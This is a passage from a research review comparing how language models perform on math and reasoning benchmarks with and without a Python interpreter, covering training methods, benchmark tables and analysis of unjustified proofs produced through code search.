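Reinforcement learning with the calculator raised pass@1 by 21 points and pass@16 by only 0.3. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the model scored 6 points higher on pass@1 and 7 points higher on pass@16 with the calculator than without it. Xu and Wang also report a gain of about 10 points from the calculator, but that figure comes from a model with extra training.

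Even the matched comparison may slightly favor the model with the calculator. When Xu and Wang prepared that model's fine-tuning data, they corrected arithmetic mistakes in the original solutions and sometimes used an exact solver to supply the right answer. The model may therefore have benefited from better training solutions as well as from the calculator.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that training itself widens the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool instead of Python, and gave the original and trained models 64 attempts each per question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the original never solved, and failed one that the original solved. If training had no effect,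 a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 MATH problems without tools, each model solved three that the other didn't.

Their comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. Both models were trained on the same 200 questions, but the one trained with reinforcement learning solved nine of the dependent questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the reverse happened only once. Fine-tuning on expert solutions seems to have narrowed the model's range, much as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments when each problem had a solution in only one format.

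### Problems that need insight

If tools only took over calculation, they should help little on problems where the hard part is finding an idea. To test this, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each Omni-MATH problem with an outline of its solution and rate its "algorithmic friendliness" from 1 to 5. A problem scores 5 if a textbook algorithm solves it directly, 3 if an algorithm works only after a significant mathematical insight, and 1 if it is abstract and can't be solved by computation, such as a problem that asks for a proof.

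The tool model's lead was largest on problems rated 4 or 5, but it still led by about 9 points at pass@256 on problems rated 2.5 or lower. Lin and Xu conclude that tools also help with problems that require abstract insight.

Gemini based its ratings partly on a reference solution, so a low rating may show only that the usual solution requires insight. A search that the solution's author never considered might also solve the problem. Lin and Xu don't report checking Gemini's ratings against those of human experts. The tool model also had extra training, which may account for some of the 9 points, rather than Python.

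One of their own examples shows how a model can get credit without the key insight. The problem involves two related cubic equations with positive coefficients and asks for the largest λ such that at least one of their roots, a + bi, always satisfies |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model guessed √3 from a simple case. It then used Python to find the roots in three other cases, where |b|/|a| was always larger than √3, and claimed to prove that no non-real root could have a ratio below √3. The answer is correct, but the proof is wrong. The equation z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 = 0 has the required form, and its roots −1 ± 0.1i have a ratio of only 0.1. A valid proof has to use both equations together.

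Python helped here because the numerical cases made a good guess more credible. But a benchmark that checks only final answers doesn't distinguish a supported guess from a proof, and 256 attempts give a model many chances to guess. Models that reason only in text can also guess, though a model with an interpreter can test its guesses more easily.

Other results suggest that tools help less on problems that require insight. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, the gain in geometry was still small after reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that problems centered on a conceptual idea tend to benefit less than those with a computational structure. Its model scored 75.0% on a 2025 competition set when fine-tuned on problems where the teacher model did much better with tools than without, and 69.6% when fine-tuned on randomly chosen problems.

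## Reasoning models with and without Python, 2025 to 2026

If Lin and Xu's budget argument is right, an interpreter should add less as a model writes more. OpenAI's gpt-oss models let us test this directly, because users can choose how long the models reason. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists their scores at three reasoning levels, with and without tools. The table puts their AIME 2025 scores beside those of other reasoning models. The text-only scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come from *AgentMath* (2025), and their scores with Python come from OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*. The last two rows come from *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

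| Model | Date | Setting | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Python | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Python | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Low reasoning | 37.1 | 57.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Medium reasoning | 72.1 | 90.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | High reasoning | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Low reasoning | 50.4 | 72.9 |
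| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Medium reasoning | 80.0 | 91.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | High reasoning | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Code execution | 87.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Code execution | 95.0 | 100 |

Every model scored higher with tools, but the gpt-oss models gained less from them at higher reasoning levels. The larger gpt-oss model gained 22.5 points at the low level but only 5.4 at the high level, a difference of fewer than two of the exam's 30 problems. Raising the reasoning level by one step helped the gpt-oss models more than adding tools did. In all eight such comparisons in the card, across AIME 2024 and 2025, a gpt-oss model scored higher without tools than it did with tools one reasoning level lower.

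Part of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect. On AIME 2025, tools removed 45% of the larger model's failures at the low reasoning level and 72% at the high level, but on AIME 2024 the share fell from 44% to 19%. So few failures remain that neither trend means much. Long reasoning evidently solves most of the problems that once needed Python, and AIME is now too easy to show whether Python still helps with the rest.

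OpenAI warns against comparing these Python scores with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. That is a good reason not to rank different models this way, but comparing the same model's scores with and without Python is still useful because it measures how much easier Python makes the exam.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-written questions from many academic fields, tools helped at least as much at the high reasoning level as at the low one. They raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 5.2% to 9.1% at the low level and from 14.9% to 19.0% at the high level. The smaller model gained 2 points at the low level and 6 at the high level. Web search may account for some of the gain, because many of these questions depend on specialist knowledge and the gpt-oss models can search the web as well as run Python. On GPQA Diamond, a set of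 difficult multiple-choice science questions, tools never added more than 3 points.

The newest announcements don't allow the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives a single score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and lists Humanity's Last Exam only with tools, at 57.2%. Google DeepMind's November 2026 table for Gemini 4 also gives one score per model on each benchmark. Some newer tests, such as Terminal-Bench Science, require the model to use a computer throughout, so a text-only version would make little sense. The closest result to a paired comparison for a leading 2026 model is from Tong and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, in which running code added about 7 points on algorithmic tasks if missing answers count as failures.

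### Why long reasoning and code interfere

A Python interpreter doesn't always help a reasoning model. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) prompted two small Qwen3 models to use Python without further training. Over five sets of competition problems, average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.2% to 29.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both drops are within the margin of error, but neither model showed gains like those in the table above.

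In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason mainly in text, to use Python on 100 problems. It wrote code for only half of them. When they added a sentence at the start of its reasoning that proposed several Python calls, it wrote code for 90%. But R1 still tended to work through a long calculation in text before calling Python, and it often redid the calculation in text after getting the result.

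These habits make sense for a model without tools, because repeating a calculation can catch a mistake if the model's arithmetic is unreliable. Once an interpreter has done the arithmetic, repeating it only uses up tokens.

The CoRT method corrects both habits by inserting hints into R1's reasoning. When R1 began a tedious calculation in text, the researchers added a sentence suggesting Python and opened a code block, so that the model continued in code. When it began to recheck an output, they added "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations." They still let the model check the logic of its code. In one AIME problem about volumes, the hints saved about 5,000 tokens.

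Li and colleagues first tried having language models place the hints, but the placement was too imprecise. They therefore edited solutions to 30 old AIME problems by hand and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the edited solutions. This model then generated solutions to 820 other problems. The researchers removed any with a wrong answer or either habit, then trained the final version on the rest and the original 30.

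| Version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72.9 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| Code, with only the opening sentence | 77.3 | 65.0 | 81.8 |
| Code, 30 solutions with hints | 72.1 | 60.2 | 77.8 |
| Code, 830 solutions after filtering | 76.7 | 67.1 | 81.3 |

The hints mainly reduced token use. Training on solutions that had only the opening sentence gave slightly higher average accuracy than the full method, but on AIME 2024 the full method used 40% to 50% fewer tokens. The 30 edited solutions alone cut token use by about 30% compared with text and left accuracy almost unchanged.

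The hints also changed how the model used code. In the version with only the opening sentence, 68% of the code checked a result the model had already reached in text, though another passage of the paper gives this share as 82%. With the full method, 49% of the code checked results and 51% performed new calculations. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the code.

Li and colleagues also report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 48.1% to 56.4%, with about half as many tokens on AIME. The gain came from combining the tool with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, a text-only model that another team trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, averaged 56.3%. The clearer benefit of the tool for the small model was again shorter solutions.

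### Letting the code do the reasoning

Hwang and colleagues made a more radical change and removed the text between programs. They describe three faults in solutions that alternate text and code:

- The model finishes the derivation in text and runs code only to confirm the answer.
- It makes a mistake in a calculation in text, then types the wrong value into the program as a constant, where the interpreter can't detect it.
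- It describes an algorithm step by step in text, and the code merely repeats the description.

In their method, ThinC, the model writes one short plan and then nothing but code until it answers:

- Alternating text and code: question → text → code → output → text → code → output → … → answer
- ThinC: question → plan → code → output → code → output → … → answer

ThinC is still a form of stepwise tool execution, and it keeps some prose because the model explains its steps in code comments. The second fault could still occur in a milder form. In the examples that Hwang and colleagues used to generate training data, every program starts afresh and the model types in earlier results as constants, which it could miscopy.

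After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, ThinC-4B averaged 78.1% on three AIME exams, HMMT 2025 (a university-run contest for high-school students) and BeyondAIME, a harder set. That was 13 points above its starting model and 3 points above a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, both reasoning only in text. The 13-point difference includes the effect of ThinC-4B's additional training. All models were limited to 32,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of those that reason only in text.

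The comparison with ASTER-4B is fairer because that model started from the same version of Qwen3 and went through similar training, but it alternates text and code. ThinC scored about 4 points higher on average, made 6.1 tool calls per problem instead of 11.1, and used about 12% fewer tokens. Four-fifths of its lead came from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2026, and it led by 1 or 2 points on the other three. The reduction in tool calls is therefore clearer than the gain in accuracy.

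As evidence that ThinC reasons in code, Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of its final answers appeared in the output of at least one program, compared with 88.4% for ReTool. But a program that only checks an answer usually prints it too, so this measure can't distinguish reasoning in code from checking. ThinC also wrote more code than ASTER, averaging 349 lines per solution against 102, but longer code doesn't necessarily do more of the reasoning.

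In one of the ThinC paper's own examples, most of the code checks an answer that the model already has. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. ThinC first rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then runs a program that tries pairs of values and finds the correct answer, 70. Four more programs rerun the search, split the results into odd and even numbers, count them again using the rewritten expression, and list the missing numbers.

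Hwang and colleagues found that ThinC, which leaves out the text, recovered from failed programs more often than ASTER. When the first program failed with an error, ASTER still answered correctly 52.1% of the time. ThinC did so 64% to 69% of the time after one, two or three consecutive failures. After five, the rates were 33.3% for ThinC and 18.5% for ASTER. The models didn't necessarily fail on the same problems, so part of the difference may reflect which problems caused the errors. The test also covers only failures that produce an error message.

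### Habits that go with good interpreter use

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, asked which habits distinguish models that use an interpreter well. They tested three models of similar size on SymBench, a set of mathematical, logical and planning tasks. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 66.5% of the tasks. Two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, solved 36.2% and 10.3%.

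A larger language model then classified the reasoning in each solution. Qwen3-8B set subgoals, checked results and worked backward from the goal in at least 96% of its solutions. It abandoned a failing approach in 44%, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama. Qwen3-8B also used words such as "let", "check" and "wait" much more often.

These three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the habits caused the higher accuracy. The researchers therefore tried to add the habits to models. Each time a model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced its stop marker with one of the three words, which made it continue. Doing this twice with "let" raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.9% to 30.1% in mathematics and from 20.0% to 23.2% in optimization. "Wait" didn't help with either, and all three words lowered the mathematics score of the smaller Qwen3-4B.

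They also rewrote training solutions to include the habits, then applied ReTool's two training stages. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Ordinary ReTool solutions (%) | Solutions with added habits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

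Training on the rewritten solutions helped both ordinary models but lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, by more than 8 points. Qwen3-8B already had the habits that these solutions demonstrate, and after the training it used words such as "let" and "check" less often than the version trained on ordinary solutions. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest that this loss contributed to the drop in accuracy. The rewritten solutions did help the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to reason at length.

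This is consistent with CoRT. Ordinary models may check too little, while a reasoning model with an interpreter may already check too much, so the same training examples can help one and harm the other.

### Code instead of long reasoning

An interpreter could also replace some long reasoning. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared four ordinary instruction-tuned models that could run Python with four reasoning models that worked in text.

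CodeAdapt lets a model alternate text and code for up to ten turns and needs no fine-tuning. For each task, the model makes several attempts at five practice problems. The researchers then test each of its best solutions by putting it in the prompt as an example while the model tries the other four problems. They keep the two that lead to the highest scores, because a correct answer may come from a trick that doesn't work on other problems.

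Across eight tasks, including writing under constraints and correcting typos, CodeAdapt averaged 66.5 and the reasoning models averaged 61.9. With CodeAdapt, three of the four ordinary models beat their reasoning counterparts. Results on the three mathematical and logical tasks were mixed, and are shown here as averages over the four model pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | Countdown | Logic puzzles | AIME 2023 to 2025 |
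|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, text | 39.7 | 51.2 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary model, Python without examples | 31.3 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary model, CodeAdapt | 89.5 | 72.7 | 48.8 |
| Reasoning model, text | 81.6 | 72.8 | 71.8 |

On AIME, all four reasoning models beat their CodeAdapt counterparts, by an average of 23 points. Python helped the ordinary models considerably, but it didn't make up for their lack of training in long reasoning.

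In this version of Countdown, the model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Python without examples lowered average accuracy, but adding two examples raised it to almost 90%. Only the target changes between problems, so a search program that solves one can be reused for the next. The examples added only about 1 point on AIME, whose problems have no common form.

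The reasoning models had neither Python nor examples, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models with code would beat reasoning models with code. Some of the pairs are also loosely matched, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was paired with a "Lite" model from the next generation. CodeAdapt's advantage in token use is more consistent, with 10% to 81% fewer tokens than the reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that CodeAdapt can replace reasoning models, and they give AIME as an example of where it can't.

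### Gains and losses outside mathematics

Competition mathematics may not represent other reasoning tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, built ReasonZoo, a benchmark with nine categories, and tested four reasoning models on it: three sizes of Qwen3 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model worked in text, with a single program, and with tool calls over several turns. The table averages the four models' scores.

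| Category | Text (%) | Single program (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number calculation (rotations, base conversion) | 44.9 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| School competition problems | 27.5 | 34.8 | 31.8 |
| Puzzles such as Sudoku | 22.8 | 54.7 | 53.2 |
| Decoding messages and correcting errors | 53.2 | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| Boolean logic | 69.6 | 59.1 | 73.2 |
| Everyday logic puzzles | 62.0 | 60.6 | 74.2 |
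| Operations research (planning, network flow) | 40.0 | 46.5 | 52.0 |
| Physics | 32.5 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| Formal language | 25.0 | 24.7 | 33.4 |

Tools helped most with puzzles, where a program can search through the possibilities. A single program was enough for these searches and for decoding messages. Working over several turns beat a single program by the most in Boolean logic and everyday logic puzzles, where single programs did worse than reasoning in text.

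The advantage of several turns also depended on the model. Averaged over all nine categories, the two smaller Qwen3 models scored slightly higher with a single program, by 2 to 3 points. Qwen3-235B scored 61.0% over several turns and 52.8% with a single program, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.3% and 36.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 points lower with a single program than in text.

Physics is the clear exception. Both ways of using tools lowered the score of all four models, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 41% to 9% with a single program and to 17% with tool use over several turns. The questions cover mechanics, including collisions, springs, friction and projectiles. Setting up the right equations is often the hard part of such problems, which would explain why Python adds little but not why scores fell so much. Some of the loss may come from grading, if programs printed decimals where the reference answer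 was a formula or had a different unit.

Some of the gains may also be inflated. When solving problems in text, Qwen3-235B scored 13 points lower than the much smaller Qwen3-32B in number calculation and 21 points lower in Boolean logic. A larger model from the same family shouldn't normally do so much worse, so its text solutions may have run out of tokens or used a format that the grader rejected. If so, avoiding that problem could account for part of its overall 15-point gain from tools.

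Zhao and colleagues found that tools slightly lowered accuracy when models had a limit below about 8,000 tokens. The gpt-oss models, however, gained most from tools at their lowest reasoning level. These findings are compatible because a model that reasons briefly can still finish its solution, while a strict limit can cut off a long solution before the tool helps.

The paper also concludes that tools reduce overthinking, meaning unnecessary reasoning after a model has found the answer. Its measure is roughly the share of a model's tokens written up to the first correct answer, which rose from 16% to 34% for Qwen3-235B when it used tools. But the token counts suggest that the share rose because the model took longer to find the answer, not because it stopped sooner afterward. In the problems it solved, Qwen3-235B took an average of 3,044 tokens to reach the correct answer with tools and 1,387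 without them. It then wrote another 6,541 tokens with tools and 6,322 without.

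## What tool access does to the written reasoning

Most of the comparisons so far count correct final answers, but a correct answer can come with a poor argument. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined whether access to Python makes this more common. They concluded that models with an interpreter get more answers right but reason less well, because the models narrow their reasoning to what the tool can compute. They call this tool-induced myopia. Using Python for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

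### Problems that Python can't finish

PyMath is a benchmark of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. The researchers selected them from four sources by having GPT-5 judge whether Python would help with each problem and whether Python alone could solve it. Omni-MATH supplied 1,448 of the problems, all with a difficulty rating of at least 5 out of 10. The researchers used 1,000 problems to test models and kept the rest for training.

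Two of the researchers also labeled 40 random problems. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had marked as suitable, so perhaps a quarter of PyMath doesn't fit the description.

Seven models, all from before the end of 2025, attempted the test problems with and without an interpreter. The study recorded final-answer accuracy and assessed the reasoning in three ways:

- **Win rate** comes from pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 reads a model's solution with Python and its solution without, scores each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and picks the better one. The researchers adapted these categories from *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on the USA Math Olympiad.
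- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out, again according to GPT-5.
- **Step score** comes from a small model trained to spot wrong steps.

All three use only solutions with a correct final answer, to separate the quality of the reasoning from success on the problem.

### Two headline figures from two models

| Model | Accuracy, text / Python (%) | Comparisons won, text / Python (%) | Steps missing, text / Python (%) |
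|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 / 49.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 48.1 / 49.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 / 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 / 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 40.2 / 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 / 52.8 |

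According to the abstract, tools raise accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, and models without tools win up to 41.5% more often in comparisons of reasoning. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, from 45.1% to 64.4%. The 41.5% is a relative difference for GPT-4.1-mini: its text solutions won 58.6% of comparisons and its Python solutions won 41.4% (58.6 / 41.4 = 1.415), a lead of 17.2 percentage points.

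No model shows both effects at close to this size. GPT-4.1-mini became slightly less accurate with Python, and o4-mini's Python solutions won slightly more comparisons than its text solutions. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained the most accuracy, and they were also the only models whose Python solutions won more comparisons. This does not fit well with Megagon Labs' summary of the study, *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, which describes worse reasoning as the tradeoff for higher accuracy.

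Text solutions won more often for the other five models, though some of these leads are small. If GPT-5 compared only problems that a model solved both ways, there were at most 246 pairs for GPT-4.1, and its split of 54.4% to 45.6% could easily be due to chance. The leads for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 are harder to attribute to chance, and so is Claude's lead in the opposite direction.

The miss rate is more consistent, rising by 0.7 to 5 points with Python for all seven models. However, the study's code, in Megagon Labs' *TIM* repository, calculates the miss rate separately for each version's correct solutions. The Python and text solutions therefore cover different problems, and for o4-mini the Python solutions probably cover many harder ones. Harder problems are a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1-mini, which solved fewer problems with Python and still left out more steps. The measure also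 penalizes valid alternative methods, which may be why even the text solutions lack 39% to 54% of the reference steps.

With tools, the step score fell for six of the seven models. The score is a poor measure of strong models, though, since without tools GPT-4.1-mini gets 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers perform poorly on long, self-correcting solutions.

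### A search in place of a proof

One PyMath problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers plus the product of another two equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the numbers n to n + 5. There are 15 ways to divide them into three pairs and three choices for the product on its own side, which makes 45 equations. Gemini solved three of them by algebra. One was

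n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = (n + 4)(n + 5)

which reduces to n² − 3n − 18 = 0 and gives n = 6. For the rest, Gemini wrote a Python script that tried every pairing for each n up to some limit. The script found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

The answer is correct, but the search doesn't rule out a solution beyond its limit. The missing step is a short one. However the numbers are paired, the single product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The sum therefore exceeds the single product by at least

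n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. Only six values of n remain, and a script that checks all of them completes the proof.

Gemini's answer was right because every solution happened to lie within its search range. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists this as one way an invalid solution can reach a correct answer.

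In another example, a chess piece moves one square horizontally or diagonally, and the task is to find how many squares of a 7 × 7 board it can visit without repeating one, starting in a corner. o4-mini correctly answered 43. It mentioned a computer search for a path of that length, but justified the upper limit only by citing a "cut-counting" argument that it never gave. Finding a path of 43 squares proves that 43 is possible, but not that 44 is impossible. A path of 44 squares is impossible because every move changes the column by one, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the path can include at most 22 squares in the odd columns, for a total of 43.

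### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that reasoning became less coherent as the number of tool calls increased. Problem difficulty may cause both, since harder problems take more calls and are harder to explain, so the correlation doesn't establish that the extra calls made the reasoning less coherent. The pattern is also less consistent across models. Claude Opus 4 used Python on 99.8% of problems, more than any other model, and its Python solutions had the highest win rate, but its step score fell by 20 points, the largest drop. Code length and complexity did not correlate significantly with the miss rate.

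GPT-5 found fewer arithmetic errors in solutions written with Python, but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy for nearly every model. The share of solutions with no errors also fell. The increase in non-arithmetic errors suggests that models were leaving out reasoning they would otherwise have written. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) similarly suggests that short pieces of code and their output may have replaced some of the longer written reasoning on MATH and Omni-MATH, where Python sometimes reduced token use but brought only weak gains in accuracy.

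### Training a model to explain its results

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code output only as a hint and derive the solution mathematically. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of solutions, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

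Here y₊ is the preferred solution and y₋ is the rejected one. Their probabilities are given by π under the model being trained and by π₀ under the original model. The logistic function is σ, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred solution becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions using the extra sentence, then made the rejected ones by rewriting passages to rely on code output and skip derivations. Both had the same correct answer, so the training rewarded only the difference in reasoning.

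| GPT-4.1 with Python | Accuracy (%) | Wins against ordinary Python solutions (%) | Steps missing (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.0 | – | 49.9 | 85.9 |
| Extra sentence | 25.1 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

DPO improved the win rate and the miss rate, but the step score went down. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000. The improvement may also be partly stylistic, because the rejected solutions were generated under instructions to use phrases such as "the computation suggests." A model could learn to avoid those phrases without giving a better argument. ThinC does the opposite and puts almost all the reasoning into code, but Hwang and colleagues designed it to get more answers right rather than to explain them.

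### How reliable the judge was

GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, so any bias in its judgments could affect most of the results. To check those judgments, the researchers read ten Python solutions from each model, choosing correct ones that had lost to the text version, had a flagged step and had the highest rates of missing steps. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). The rate among ordinary solutions is presumably lower, since the researchers chose the most suspicious ones.

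Other studies give reasons for caution about using models as graders. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 graded 48 flawed olympiad proofs and accepted seven. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, agreement between a model judge and human experts averaged 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.61 to 0.68.

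It isn't clear which way such errors would shift the comparison. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that model judges were too generous to student solutions with a plausible approach or a correct endpoint. The same bias could hide gaps in the Python solutions. By contrast, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a model marked students down for skipping steps their course allowed them to skip. A judge like that would exaggerate the problem.

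### Unjustified answers without tools

Models also gave unjustified answers before they had an interpreter. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad medalists and people with advanced training read models' solutions to 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. One common fault was "proof by example," in which a model draws a general conclusion from a few cases. A model with Python can check thousands of cases, but the general conclusion is still unjustified.

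Newer models do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. But Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an omitted proof as an error, so a solution like Gemini's could have passed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) did ask models to justify their verdicts on proofs, and found a smaller gap between verdict and justification in the best and largest models.

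GPT-6's results on *DecoyCount* (2026) suggest that an interpreter still doesn't supply a missing insight. Models count things in images that contain a visual trap, with or without a cue identifying it. Python raised GPT-6's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.7% without the cue and from 46.7% to 57.7% with it, so the cue helped more when the model had Python. According to the paper, this doesn't show that computation harms reasoning, because the model also reasoned for longer with the tool.

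### When the number is enough

If only the number matters, as on AIME, a correct answer doesn't need a proof. Python raised o4-mini's accuracy on PyMath by 19 points, so someone who needs only the answers would do better with it, regardless of how GPT-5 judged the explanations. A correct computation is also evidence for an answer. If a script finds no counterexample among the first million cases, that usually justifies more confidence.

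Computation alone can prove the answer to some problems. A correct program that checks every case of a finite problem proves the result, and checking that a proposed arrangement satisfies all the constraints proves that it is a solution. *MathConstraint* (2026) uses combinatorial problems of this kind, with verified answers. Access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on them from 18.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 66.9% to 80.9%.

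The defense fails when the search covers only some of the possibilities and nothing rules out the rest. For example, a script that looks for positive integer solutions to x² − 61y² = 1 by trying every y up to 100 million finds none, but y = 226,153,980 gives one. A formula based on small cases can fail much sooner. If we place points on a circle and connect every pair, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. Claude Opus 4 took a similar risk on a PyMath problem that asked for a formula in n. It matched a pattern for n = 2, 3 and 4 and set out to verify it with more code.

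Computation is also not enough when the task is to prove something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, the received view is that mathematicians aim to derive their claims logically from axioms, and the philosopher Gottlob Frege held that mathematics always prefers proof, where possible, to confirmation by induction. A list of confirmed cases may persuade a mathematician that a theorem is true, but it would count for little as a proof.

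A complete argument is useful even to someone who wants only the number, because it lets them check the answer without already knowing it, and outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key. Even with Python, o4-mini got more than a third of PyMath wrong, and a search that stops too early can look just like one that found everything. In *ReVision* (2026), tools raised the overall accuracy of a large Qwen3.5 model on all six sets of image questions, but the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without tools.

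## Choosing text or code for each problem

Code helps with some problems and gets in the way on others, so a model might do best by choosing between text and code for each problem. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models make this choice. It uses 14 tasks that a Python program can, in principle, solve, including multiplication, competition problems, logic puzzles and planning moves for robots. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, attempted all 14 tasks, and o1-preview attempted five of them.

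### How often GPT-4o chose badly

OpenAI's Code Interpreter lets a GPT model run Python and decide when to do so. The table compares letting the model choose with instructing it to use only text or only code.

| GPT-4o (%) | Text only | Code only | Free choice | Answered with code under free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 | 84 | 77 |
| Counting letters in a word | 71 | 100 | 89 | 90 |
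| GSM-Hard | 80 | 82 | 79 | 84 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 | 76 | 57 |
| Game 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Mean of all 14 tasks | 65.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | – |

Letting the model choose between text and code did only slightly better than instructing it to use either one. Using the better instruction for each task, without looking at individual problems, would have raised the mean to 74.4%.

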